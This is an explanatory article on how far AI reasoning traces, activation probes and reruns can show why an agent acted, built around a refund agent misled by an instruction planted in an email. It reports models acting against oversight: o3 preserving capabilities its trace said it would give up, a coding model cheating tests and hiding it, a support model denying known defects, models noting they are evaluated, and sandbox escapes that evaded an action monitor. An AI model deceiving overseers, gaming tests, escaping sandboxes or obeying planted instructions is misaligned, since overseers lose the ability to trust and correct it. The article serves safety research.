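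A monitor can have a high sensitivity score and still miss most of the cases that the intervention caused. If the monitor in the refund example flags 350 of the 500 refunds, its score reaches the cap of 1. But 300 of those flags could be on refunds that would have happened anyway, leaving only 50 for the 200 refunds that the line caused. Fu and colleagues prove that the score is only an upper limit on the share of caused cases the monitor detects. They also derive a lower limit, (*d* + *R* − 1) / *R* or zero if that is negative, which is 25% here. Guan and colleagues published equivalent limits in October 2026. The two limits are equal when the behavior never occurs without the intervention, so tests with that property give the clearest results.

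When a study runs each question only a few times, chance can decide which questions it keeps. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran each question four times per condition and kept the questions on which the cue appeared to help. Bürger and colleagues found that choosing cases and scoring them from the same runs biases the result significantly, and used separate batches of 1,000 runs for the two steps.

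### How much can a trace add?

Information theory sets a limit on what even a perfect monitor could gain from a trace. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) call the prompt *X*, the trace *Z*, the output *O* and the property of interest *Y*. For a refund agent, *Y* might be whether the refund exceeds the price of the damaged item.

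The gain from the trace, δ, is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the trace, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. The paper proves that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already knows the prompt. For example, if it is 0.02 nats, reading the trace can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, and if it is zero, reading the trace cannot raise it.

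A trace can also be informative about the output and still useless for a given purpose. The paper splits the information that a trace carries about the output into two parts:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*).

The last term is information about everything else in the output. The refund agent's trace might let someone predict the exact wording of its reply to the customer without helping them predict whether the refund is too large.

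Real monitors fall short of the best possible one for two reasons. With an information gap, the monitor misjudges what output will follow from the trace, perhaps because the trace gives words private meanings. With elicitation error, the monitor would misjudge the property it is checking for even if it knew the output. According to the paper, elicitation error is probably the larger problem with current models, because they have little ability to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

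In Li and colleagues' other experiment, a jury of three OpenAI models acted as the monitor, assessing analyses of possible security flaws in 59 pieces of code. The jury performed poorly even though it had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Its verdicts on DeepSeek-14B's analyses were exactly right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters hidden in a string would cause a memory overflow. The jury accepted this, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

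A human expert given the same materials agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the task was feasible. The jurors, GPT-5.4 and two weaker models, are no longer among the strongest available, and a newer monitor might do better. The result is still a reason not to blame the trace whenever a monitor fails. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a sequence of five conditions and recommends looking for the first one that failed.

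The information-theoretic account also assumes that *Y* depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt. This assumption holds when *Y* is whether a refund was too large, but not when *Y* is whether a planted line caused the refund. The account therefore measures how well a trace predicts an action, but does not establish why the agent took it.

### What a flag is worth

The probability that a flagged run is harmful depends on how common harmful runs are, as well as on the monitor's accuracy. Suppose 2% of an agent's runs are harmful, and a monitor reading the traces flags 80% of the harmful runs and 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 runs, it flags 160 of the 200 harmful ones and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so about 25% of the flagged runs are harmful.

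| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 40 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 |
| Share harmful | about 25% | about 0.4% |

A flag raises the probability of harm from 2% to 25%, so three out of four flags are false alarms. This evidence justifies delaying a payment and asking a person to look at it, but it is too weak to conclude that the agent did something wrong.

Cutting false alarms would help more here than catching more of the harmful runs. If the monitor flagged 1% of harmless runs instead of 5%, 62% of flagged runs would be harmful. If it caught every harmful run but kept its 5% false-alarm rate, that share would rise only to 29%.

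The low risk among unflagged runs depends on the monitor continuing to catch 80% of the harmful ones. If a new model or a new kind of attack cut that to 20%, 1.7% of unflagged runs would be harmful, only slightly below the 2% rate among all runs. An operator who measured the monitor on last year's model could miss this change.

### Is an incomplete account good enough?

The case for using traces rests partly on how language models work. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass through a model allows only a limited depth of computation. A problem that needs a long and unpredictable series of steps therefore pushes the model to write down intermediate results and read them back, so some of the work should be visible in the text. An engineer diagnosing a failure can learn much less from the final answer alone.

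*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that reasoning traces are useful for safety because models reason in human language, which lets people look for signs of an intent to misbehave. The paper accepts that some misbehavior will go unnoticed, as with every known method of oversight, and recommends using traces alongside other safeguards.

Reasoning traces can omit causes and rationalize decisions. The thyroid experiments show that this can happen even when the model needs its trace to reach the answer, so Nwadike and colleagues' argument cannot guarantee that a trace is a complete account. Influences that the trace leaves out can still affect the reasoning written in it.

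In reply, Anwar and colleagues argue in their October paper that monitorability is a weaker requirement than complete faithfulness. A monitor needs evidence about what the agent will do, and an incomplete trace can provide it. Suppose the refund agent's trace leaves out the planted instruction but includes the plan "refund 80 euros; no damage reported". A monitor could stop that payment without learning where the idea came from. Even a rationalization can help if it reveals the action it is meant to justify.

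This reply is convincing for someone deciding whether to allow a request, but it does not help a developer or an investigator who needs to know why the agent acted.

A trace can also fail to predict what an agent does, and the same paper collects examples from developers' and researchers' reports. In one test, a version of OpenAI's o3 had to select random strings, which researchers would supposedly use as training data to remove some of its capabilities. The model correctly identified the random strings in its trace, but in its tool call it selected other text intended to preserve the capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rarely promised to continue working after a conversation had ended, which it had no means of doing. When it did promise this, it had often planned in its trace not to. (OpenAI based each estimate on only two to five such replies.) On a mathematics problem, Anthropic's Claude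 Opus 4.5 wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237. The sum is wrong, but 237 was the correct answer to the problem, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had memorized it.

These cases show that a monitor should check the request itself as well as the plan in the trace, because an agent's actions can differ from its trace. We cannot tell from these cases how often that happens.

### Training models to write more informative traces

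How much a trace reveals depends on how developers train the model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help with monitoring are already weakening. Training can also reduce monitorability unintentionally. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes one such loss to rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted.

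*Monitorability Is Trainable*, the October 2026 paper by Anwar and colleagues, shows that training can also improve matters. For each prompt *x*, the method samples *n* pairs of a trace *z* and an output *o*. It rewards a trace for making its own output more likely than the other traces for that prompt do. The reward for pair *i*, before an adjustment for the output's length, is

log π(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) − log [ (1/*n*) Σₖ π(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*) ],

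where π is the probability the model assigns to the output. The method concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalizes changes in which outputs follow a given trace, which makes it costly for the model to invent a private code. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model does not learn to please or evade a particular one.

The researchers tried this on three models whose traces had become less informative:

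- They had trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which lowered its monitorability score. On one set of science questions, the method recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length.
- A small coding model had learned to pass the visible tests by cheating and to conceal this from a monitor. The share of cheating solutions fell from 86% to 27%, and the share of those that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37%. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.
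- A customer-support model had learned to deny known product defects. Denials fell from 56% to 25% of the relevant cases, and the monitor caught 93% of the remaining ones, up from 40%.

The coding result is less impressive after accounting for base rates. At the rates after training, about 78% of flagged solutions would be cheats, but so would about 19% of unflagged ones. Before training, the monitor flagged honest solutions more often than cheating ones, so a flag was slight evidence of honesty.

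Much of the improvement came from changes in behavior. When the researchers gave the original coding model traces from the retrained one, the share of its programs that passed all the tests rose from 12% to 48%. The retrained model had mostly learned to write traces that lead to honest code, rather than just to confess to the same cheating. The swap is also good evidence that traces affected what this model did. The change in behavior is welcome for a developer, but it means the training is not a neutral way to find out what a model was already thinking.

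The method also helped models whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting from partial traces whether a model's response would be safe. On HarmBench, for example, a monitor's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. These were controlled experiments, and the paper leaves open whether the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

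Fu and colleagues trained models more directly to describe how cues in the prompt affected them. They used three methods, based on example traces, rewards, and feedback about the model's own traces. All three generally raised both the upper and lower limits on detection, but not on every task. After one of them, Qwen3.5-4B's upper-limit score on logic questions, which is the score usually reported, rose by 12 points while its lower-limit score fell by 6.

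Such training can also make a mention of a cue weaker evidence that the model followed it. Fu and colleagues' example traces discuss the cue even when the model rejects it or the cue has no effect. If a refund agent trained this way wrote about a planted instruction, the mention alone would reveal little about whether it had obeyed. An investigator would have to read what the agent wrote about the instruction, and the developer would have to repeat the cue tests on the retrained model to learn how far to trust its traces.

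## Why can reasoning be missing, and can internal activations replace it?

An investigator can weigh a reasoning trace only if the model wrote one and someone still has it. The trace for the 80-euro refund may be missing because the company that runs the model is withholding it, the shop's harness discarded it, or the model issued the refund without writing down any reasons.

One possible substitute is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each token. They exist whether or not the model writes anything. Reading them requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it computes.

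| Why there is no full trace | What may still exist | Who could examine it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider withholds or summarizes it | The raw trace | The provider |
| The harness did not save what it received | A copy held by the provider | The provider |
| The model did the work without writing | Activations | Anyone with the weights and the exact text the model read and wrote |
| The model left something out of its trace | The partial trace and the activations | Anyone with the weights and the exact text |

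### Traces the provider keeps back

Businesses that build agents on Claude or OpenAI's models get at most a summary of the reasoning trace. Google's developer interface for Gemini also returned "thought summaries" in 2025.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning traces from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep traces useful for monitoring. It argued that a trace is informative only if the model can write it freely, so it did not want to train traces to follow its content policies. It also did not want to show users the unfiltered traces. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 developer documentation that summaries of reasoning prevent misuse.

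The commercial reason has no bearing on evidence, but the monitoring argument is serious. A company that showed customers every trace would be under pressure to make traces polite and reassuring, and if a model learned to write them that way, its traces would be less reliable evidence of its reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which training choices reduced the information in traces and encouraged models to obscure their reasoning. This is a reason not to show traces to everyone, but it does not explain why a shop with a disputed refund, or an auditor bound to confidentiality, could not see one trace.

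For now, the shop would have to rely on the provider's account of what the trace contained. That may be acceptable in a dispute between the shop and its customer, where the provider is an outsider. It is much less acceptable if the shop blames the model, because the provider would then be supplying evidence about its own product.

### Traces that nobody saved

The harness's developers decide how much of the provider's response to keep. A log built for billing or debugging may contain only requests and results. When a long-running agent's conversation outgrows what the model can read at once, the harness often replaces the older part with a summary. Unless it also stores the original, the text that preceded an early request is lost.

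In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could also return reasoning in encrypted form. The harness passes the encrypted text back on the next turn so the model can continue from it, but the operator can't read it. An operator that stores this text has evidence that only the provider can decrypt. If the provider has agreed not to retain customers' data, it may not have a readable copy either.

This gap is the easiest to close, but an operator has to find out who keeps the raw trace, and for how long, before anything goes wrong.

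### Harder problems with nothing written

Even a perfect archive only contains reasoning that the model wrote down. A language model computes before it produces each token, and the more reasoning it can do in that computation, the less it needs to write.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from AISI, tracks how hard a mathematics problem frontier models can solve without writing any working. The researchers tested the models before release and expressed difficulty as the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested earlier got beyond about six minutes.

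The minutes measure how difficult the problems are, not how long the model took. They also apply only to math problems, which are self-contained and have one answer. An agent planning a theft would have to deal with unexpected events in real systems, so the result does not mean that Astra could silently plan 40 minutes' worth of misconduct.

The increase hardly matters for the refund agent, because older models could probably also obey a one-line instruction without writing anything. It matters more for actions that take some working out, such as finding a way around an unfamiliar payment control, where investigators could previously expect a model to write out its steps.

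Developers have noticed the same change. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's release, quotes OpenAI's report that Astra's traces contain less evidence of its misbehavior than those of earlier models. 凤凰网 reports a similar admission from Google DeepMind about Gemini 4 Argon. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that nobody intended this.

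OpenAI's November 2026 study makes that account plausible. It looked for the stages of a model's development that affect unwritten reasoning, and one was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers measure success at this with perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*tᵢ* | *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁) ),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without a trace.

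draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the same correlation. Newer models differ from older ones in size, data and design as well as perplexity, so a correlation across models cannot show how much each contributed. But lower perplexity is the main goal of pretraining. If it brings unwritten reasoning with it, developers will make their models harder to monitor simply by making them better. draganover therefore wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks they can do without a trace, as OpenAI has.

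Operators can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different model. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning at greater length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it needed more computation in total. They also improved monitoring by asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor its reasoning about those questions. This could help to stop an agent before it acts. It is weaker evidence about a refund that has already happened, because the model writes the new reasoning afterwards, in reply to an investigator.

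### More computation between words

Some models can do more unwritten work because of how their developers built them. A standard language model passes its numbers once through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A chain of steps longer than the stack has to go through the text, where someone can read it. A looped model passes its numbers through some or all of the same layers several times before it produces the token. If it has *L*fixed ordinary layers and runs *L*loop others *T* times, its effective depth is

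*L*eff = *L*fixed + *T* · *L*loop.

Ouro-2.6B, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and runs all of them four times, which gives it a depth of 192 layers without adding weights.

Many people suspected that Astra was a looped model. *The Information* reported that it used a new technique that may have made its reasoning less transparent, though Mills notes that OpenAI disputes the report. Wang and colleagues tested whether looping makes reasoning less transparent in the two Ouro models, which anyone can run. They varied the number of loops, gave the models questions that contained a cue, and had a monitor judge whether each trace revealed that the model had relied on the cue. In some runs, they also told the model not to mention the cue.

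Under that instruction, Ouro-1.4B became harder to monitor on three of the eight tasks when it ran eight loops instead of four:

| Task | Monitorability score, 4 loops | Monitorability score, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the score barely moved or showed a different pattern. Changing the loops within one model is a good experimental design because the weights and training data stay the same. Wang and colleagues also checked whether changes in accuracy could explain the changes in monitorability, and found no significant correlation between them.

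A comparison of looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth found no sign that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor, though it was noisier because the models also differed in their training. Together, the experiments show that extra loops can reduce what a small model reveals when told to conceal a cue. They do not show that looping explains Astra's shorter traces. The largest Ouro model has 2.6 billion parameters, and both Ouro models ran beyond their default of four loops in the tests that showed a decline.

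Experts whom AISI interviewed for a report in May disagreed about whether designs that keep all reasoning inside the model will replace today's designs. If that happened, one of the strongest sources of oversight would disappear, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

### Leaving things out when told to

A model might also write a long trace that omits what an investigator wants to know. Researchers study this by measuring controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about the content or form of its trace. A model that can't shape its trace on request probably can't do so to mislead a monitor either.

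In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to interpret and monitor, and models then struggled to control it. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still had trouble doing so in traces tens of thousands of words long. 凤凰网 adds that AISI limits this finding to tests with an explicit instruction and gives no figures on how often models leave content out in actual use.

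To examine what controllability scores measure, Van Deventer and colleagues gave models eight kinds of instruction. Two were to leave something out, such as a particular word, and six were to add something or change the style, for instance by numbering sentences or writing in Spanish. With the instruction alone, compliance averaged 50% for GLM-5.2 but about 8% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for OLMo-3.1-32B.

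Low scores like these are less reassuring than they look, because a model that fails to begin as instructed may still be able to control what it writes. Most of the poor scores came from traces that broke the instruction with their first token. Even then, the instruction had made compliant words more likely, though not likely enough to appear.

Omission was also a separate skill from adding and restyling. Across twelve models, the average correlation was 0.61 among scores on the six adding and restyling tasks, 0.74 between the two omission tasks, and −0.29 between the two groups. Models that were good at adding and restyling tended to be easier to monitor, while models that were good at omission were often harder to monitor. An overall controllability score combines these skills, so it could rise while omission, the skill that matters for oversight, stays the same. With only twelve models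 and two omission tasks, the result supports reporting omission separately better than it measures how much harm omission does.

### Why the two measures are only proxies

OpenAI's November study measured both reasoning without a trace and controllability. Lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a trace. Later in development, training on model-generated text and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, could each increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures "imperfect proxies" for monitorability.

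A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them out, and a model that omits a word when instructed to may never omit anything unprompted. Measures of these abilities can also miss real failures. In the thyroid experiments by Bürger and colleagues, Qwen3-8B needed its reasoning trace and had no instruction to conceal anything, yet the trace left out facts that had influenced its diagnosis.

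Researchers use proxies because a direct measure would require knowing the model's actual reasons and comparing them with the trace. They can do this in an experiment by planting a cause, but not for an ordinary run.

Models may also write differently when they suspect they are being observed. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that the evaluator was reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网 also reports. Traces collected in tests may therefore be a poor guide to traces from ordinary use, and the error could go either way.

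### Monitoring actions without the reasoning

If reasoning is missing, a monitor can still look at what the agent does. AISI tested this by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach. The monitor saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning trace. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, according to 凤凰网. For earlier models the figure was under 15%. A newer model, identified by AISI only as DERWENT, reached 32%.

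These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the researchers had told it to escape. The 45% is therefore an estimate of the model's ability to escape undetected, and a poor guide to how often the released model would try.

The monitor still caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful when misbehavior is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the overall trend will reverse by itself. A refund is easy to disguise and takes little reasoning, since it is a single call that looks the same whatever prompted it.

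### Reading a property from activations

At each layer and each token, a model's activations form a long list of numbers, often several thousand. A probe is a small program that tries to read one property from that list. The most common kind computes

*s* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1.

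To train a probe for planted instructions, a researcher would collect many emails, label each by whether it contains planted instructions, and run them through the agent's model. The researcher would record the activations at a chosen layer and adjust *w* and *b*, leaving the model unchanged, until the scores matched the labels as closely as possible. The next step would be to test the probe on emails not used in training, preferably from a different source, because a probe can do well on familiar examples by picking up an incidental pattern, such as emails with planted instructions tending to be longer.

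In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training probes on simple examples of honesty and deception in the open model Llama-3.3-70B, then applying them to more realistic situations, including one in which the model concealed insider trading. The probes scored a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the dataset. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

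Those results are strong, especially the transfer from simple examples to realistic ones, but the 1% false-alarm rate was measured on conversations unrelated to deception. Honest responses in tempting situations, such as when an agent discusses insider trading in order to refuse it, are harder to tell apart from deceptive ones. Even at a 1% rate, if 2% of an agent's responses were deceptive and the probe caught 95% of them, a third of its flags would be false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probes promising but not good enough to serve as a robust defense.

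A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model used that information. The refund agent has to process the whole email, so its activations will probably reflect a planted line whether the agent obeys it or ignores it. A probe that detects the line perfectly might give the same score in both cases, and the investigator would then learn no more from the probe than from reading the email.

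In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can read from its activations. They removed information about a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model relied on it.

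A probe that detects whether a planted line changed the agent's decision would be more useful to an investigator than one that detects whether the line was in the input. To train one, researchers could run the agent on many emails that contain planted lines, and use matched emails to label the cases where the line changed what the agent did. This is possible in principle, but the labels would have the same weakness as cue tests, which rarely show which individual runs a cue changed.

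### Changing the activations

Removing information, as Elazar and colleagues did, is a causal intervention. Researchers change part of a model's internal state, leave the rest alone and see whether the output changes. For the refund, they could remove the part of the activations that represents the planted instruction, turning *h* into *h*′, and compare the probability of the request:

effect = *P*(refund | *h*) − *P*(refund | *h*′).

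If the probability fell from 0.9 to 0.2, the representation of the planted line contributed much to the request. The researchers would also need to remove something irrelevant of the same size. If that lowered the probability just as much, they would have shown only that damaging the model disrupts it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested their explanation of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question by changing the model's internal activity. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin" without writing the name of the state. The researchers found activity that seemed to represent Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence of an unwritten step than a probe for Texas would be, because the answer changed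 as the explanation predicted.

The same study shows why such evidence can be useful even when a model explains itself. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out its last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method children learn at school, rather than the process it had used.

Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were short, whereas an agent may read hundreds of pages before it makes a request.

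Interventions also have two problems that better tools would not remove. The first is deciding what to hold fixed. Suppose the planted line led the agent to write "refund 80 euros" in its trace, and the trace then led to the request. If the researchers keep the written trace and remove the line's representation only at the last step, the refund will still go through, and the line will look irrelevant. To measure the line's full effect, they have to remove it from the start of the run onward and let the model write a new trace, but then they are observing a different run from the one that issued the refund.

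The other problem arises when an email contains both a true complaint and a planted instruction, and either would have been enough to make the agent issue a refund. The agent still issues the refund if an investigator removes only one of them, but not if the investigator removes both. The investigator would learn that the agent was vulnerable to the instruction and also had a good reason to pay, but not which of them was "the" reason, and there may be no fact about which one was.

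### Who can look inside

All of this requires the weights, which for most commercial models only the provider has. The provider can recompute activations it did not save, with small numerical differences, by running the exact text that the model read and wrote through the same weights. A shop that did not save the text, or a provider that has deleted the hidden trace, cannot recompute them.

Some proposals would let outsiders learn about a model's unwritten reasoning without access to its weights. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wants companies to have outside evaluators verify their models' "opaque serial depth", which is roughly the longest chain of steps a model can carry out without putting anything into readable text. The evaluators could rely on interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false statements, so the company would not have to reveal its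 designs. The proposal covers internal models as well as released ones. A shop could learn from the results how much reasoning its agent could do without writing it down, but not what reasoning the agent did about a particular refund.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, explains that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies report their evaluations of monitorability to the EU's AI Office. A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

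### Can activations take over from traces?

Jordan Taylor, one of the researchers behind AISI's December report, gave a personal view of current methods in a comment on the institute's May report. Taylor wrote that when researchers deliberately build a model with a hidden goal that the model is aware of, techniques that examine its internals can usually find the goal. Researchers can check the result of such a test because they planted the goal themselves, but they have no known answer to check against when a goal arises by accident in training.

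AISI's official position is more cautious. Its May report, based on 25 expert interviews and a review of research, found that current oversight methods largely work for today's systems but depend on properties that may not last, including internal representations that people can interpret. It concluded that newer methods were "not yet mature enough to compensate" for the expected losses. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that some properties that support monitoring were weakening faster than AISI had expected. Developers also have not necessarily adopted the newer methods. OpenAI treats monitorability as a main part of its argument that its systems are safe. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that when Astra was released, OpenAI was using no other technique that examined a model's internals, although it was investing in several.

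An investigator can read a trace without knowing in advance what to look for, whereas a probe of activations scores only the one property its developers chose. A sentence in the trace such as "the email tells me to refund 80 euros, so I will" can reveal a cause that nobody had suspected.

Activations may not be fully separate from written reasoning as a source of evidence. When Anwar and colleagues trained models to write more informative traces, both activation probes and text monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses. If probes work partly because models spell out their plans in words, both methods could become less accurate when a model writes less.

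## Why can a run not simply be repeated to recover what the model computed?

An investigator who has no reasoning trace or saved activations might run the refund agent again on the same email. The new run may contain different reasoning, or end without a refund, even if the model and its instructions are the same.

| What can differ | Example | What a repeat needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | The agent writes "refund" in one run and "ask for a photo" in the next | The random seed, the settings and the sampling code |
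| Rounding in the arithmetic | Two nearly tied words swap places because the server is busier | The same weights, software, type and arrangement of chips, and number of requests processed together |
| The agent's surroundings | The order database now shows a refund | Stored copies of everything the agent read, and the same version of the model |

### Random choices

A language model gives each possible next token a score, and sampling software uses the scores to pick one. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures it adds an element of chance. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the method that most modern serving software uses, which picks the token *i* with the largest value of

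ℓᵢ + *T* · *gᵢ*,

where ℓᵢ is the token's score, *T* is the temperature and *gᵢ* is a random number. The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Anyone who has the scores, the seed, the settings and the sampling code can therefore repeat the choice.

Fixing the seed is not enough, because the scores can also change between runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which sets out a procedure for replaying agents, warns that a seed does not ensure that a remote service, or even local software, will repeat a run exactly.

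### Rounding

Computers store scores with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, 100.4 rounds to 100 twice, so both small numbers are lost. In the second line, they first add up to 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. If a rival token has a score of 100 and wins ties, the model picks it after the first calculation but not after the second, even at temperature zero.

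Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, argues that running a language model rarely involves adding numbers in whatever order a chip's cores finish, so this common explanation for the changing order is usually wrong. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gives identical results.

The same request can produce different answers mainly because the load on the server varies. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes to keep the chip fully occupied. A customer who sends the same request twice cannot control how many other requests arrive at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All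 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary serving software produced identical results when the batch size and the rest of the setup stayed the same. The number of other requests in the batch could change a result, but their content never did. Cankaya found true race conditions only in certain routines for models with weights compressed to integers.

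Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Karvonen and colleagues note that limits on how much each expert can process may make a token's route depend on what else is in the batch. The content of other customers' requests could then affect the computation too. Exact repetition is still possible, since several mixture-of-experts models repeated exactly in Cankaya's tests.

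Changing the type of chip also changes the order of additions, partly because a chip's circuits determine some of that order. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on three types of Nvidia chip at temperature zero. Depending on the model and benchmark, the text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of problems.

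### How one token changes a whole run

Rounding changes the chosen token only when two candidates are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues found that at about 1% of positions, the leading token was at most about 11% more probable than the runner-up. In the usual 16-bit format, switching to another type of chip typically changed the ratio between the two probabilities by about 6%.

Close calls are rare at any one position, but a long run contains many positions. If each token independently has a probability *p* of diverging, a run of *L* tokens repeats exactly with probability

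(1 − *p*)^*L*.

If *p* is 0.1%, a 100-token reply repeats about 90% of the time and a 1,000-token run about 37% of the time. A 10,000-token run, which is not long for an agent, would repeat about once in 22,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues tested this formula by estimating *p* from the near-ties and the rounding shifts. The predicted divergence rate was typically about one and a half times the measured rate, which is fairly close given that measured rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

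Once two runs differ by one token, the model generates the rest of each reply from different text, so the replies diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) processed 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two replies to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

Measurements from June 2025 show how large the differences can become. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The least stable was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

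| Variation across the 12 configurations | 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) | 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME 2024 | 9.15 points | 0 |
| Average standard deviation of answer length, AIME 2024 | About 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| Problems with diverging answers, MATH500 | Over 90% | 2.2% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one moves the accuracy by 3.3 points. Models that did not write long reasoning varied much less. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 16-bit figures on the same problems were 1.71 points and about 211 tokens. A run is therefore harder to reproduce when the agent reasons at length, although an investigator would learn more from its trace.

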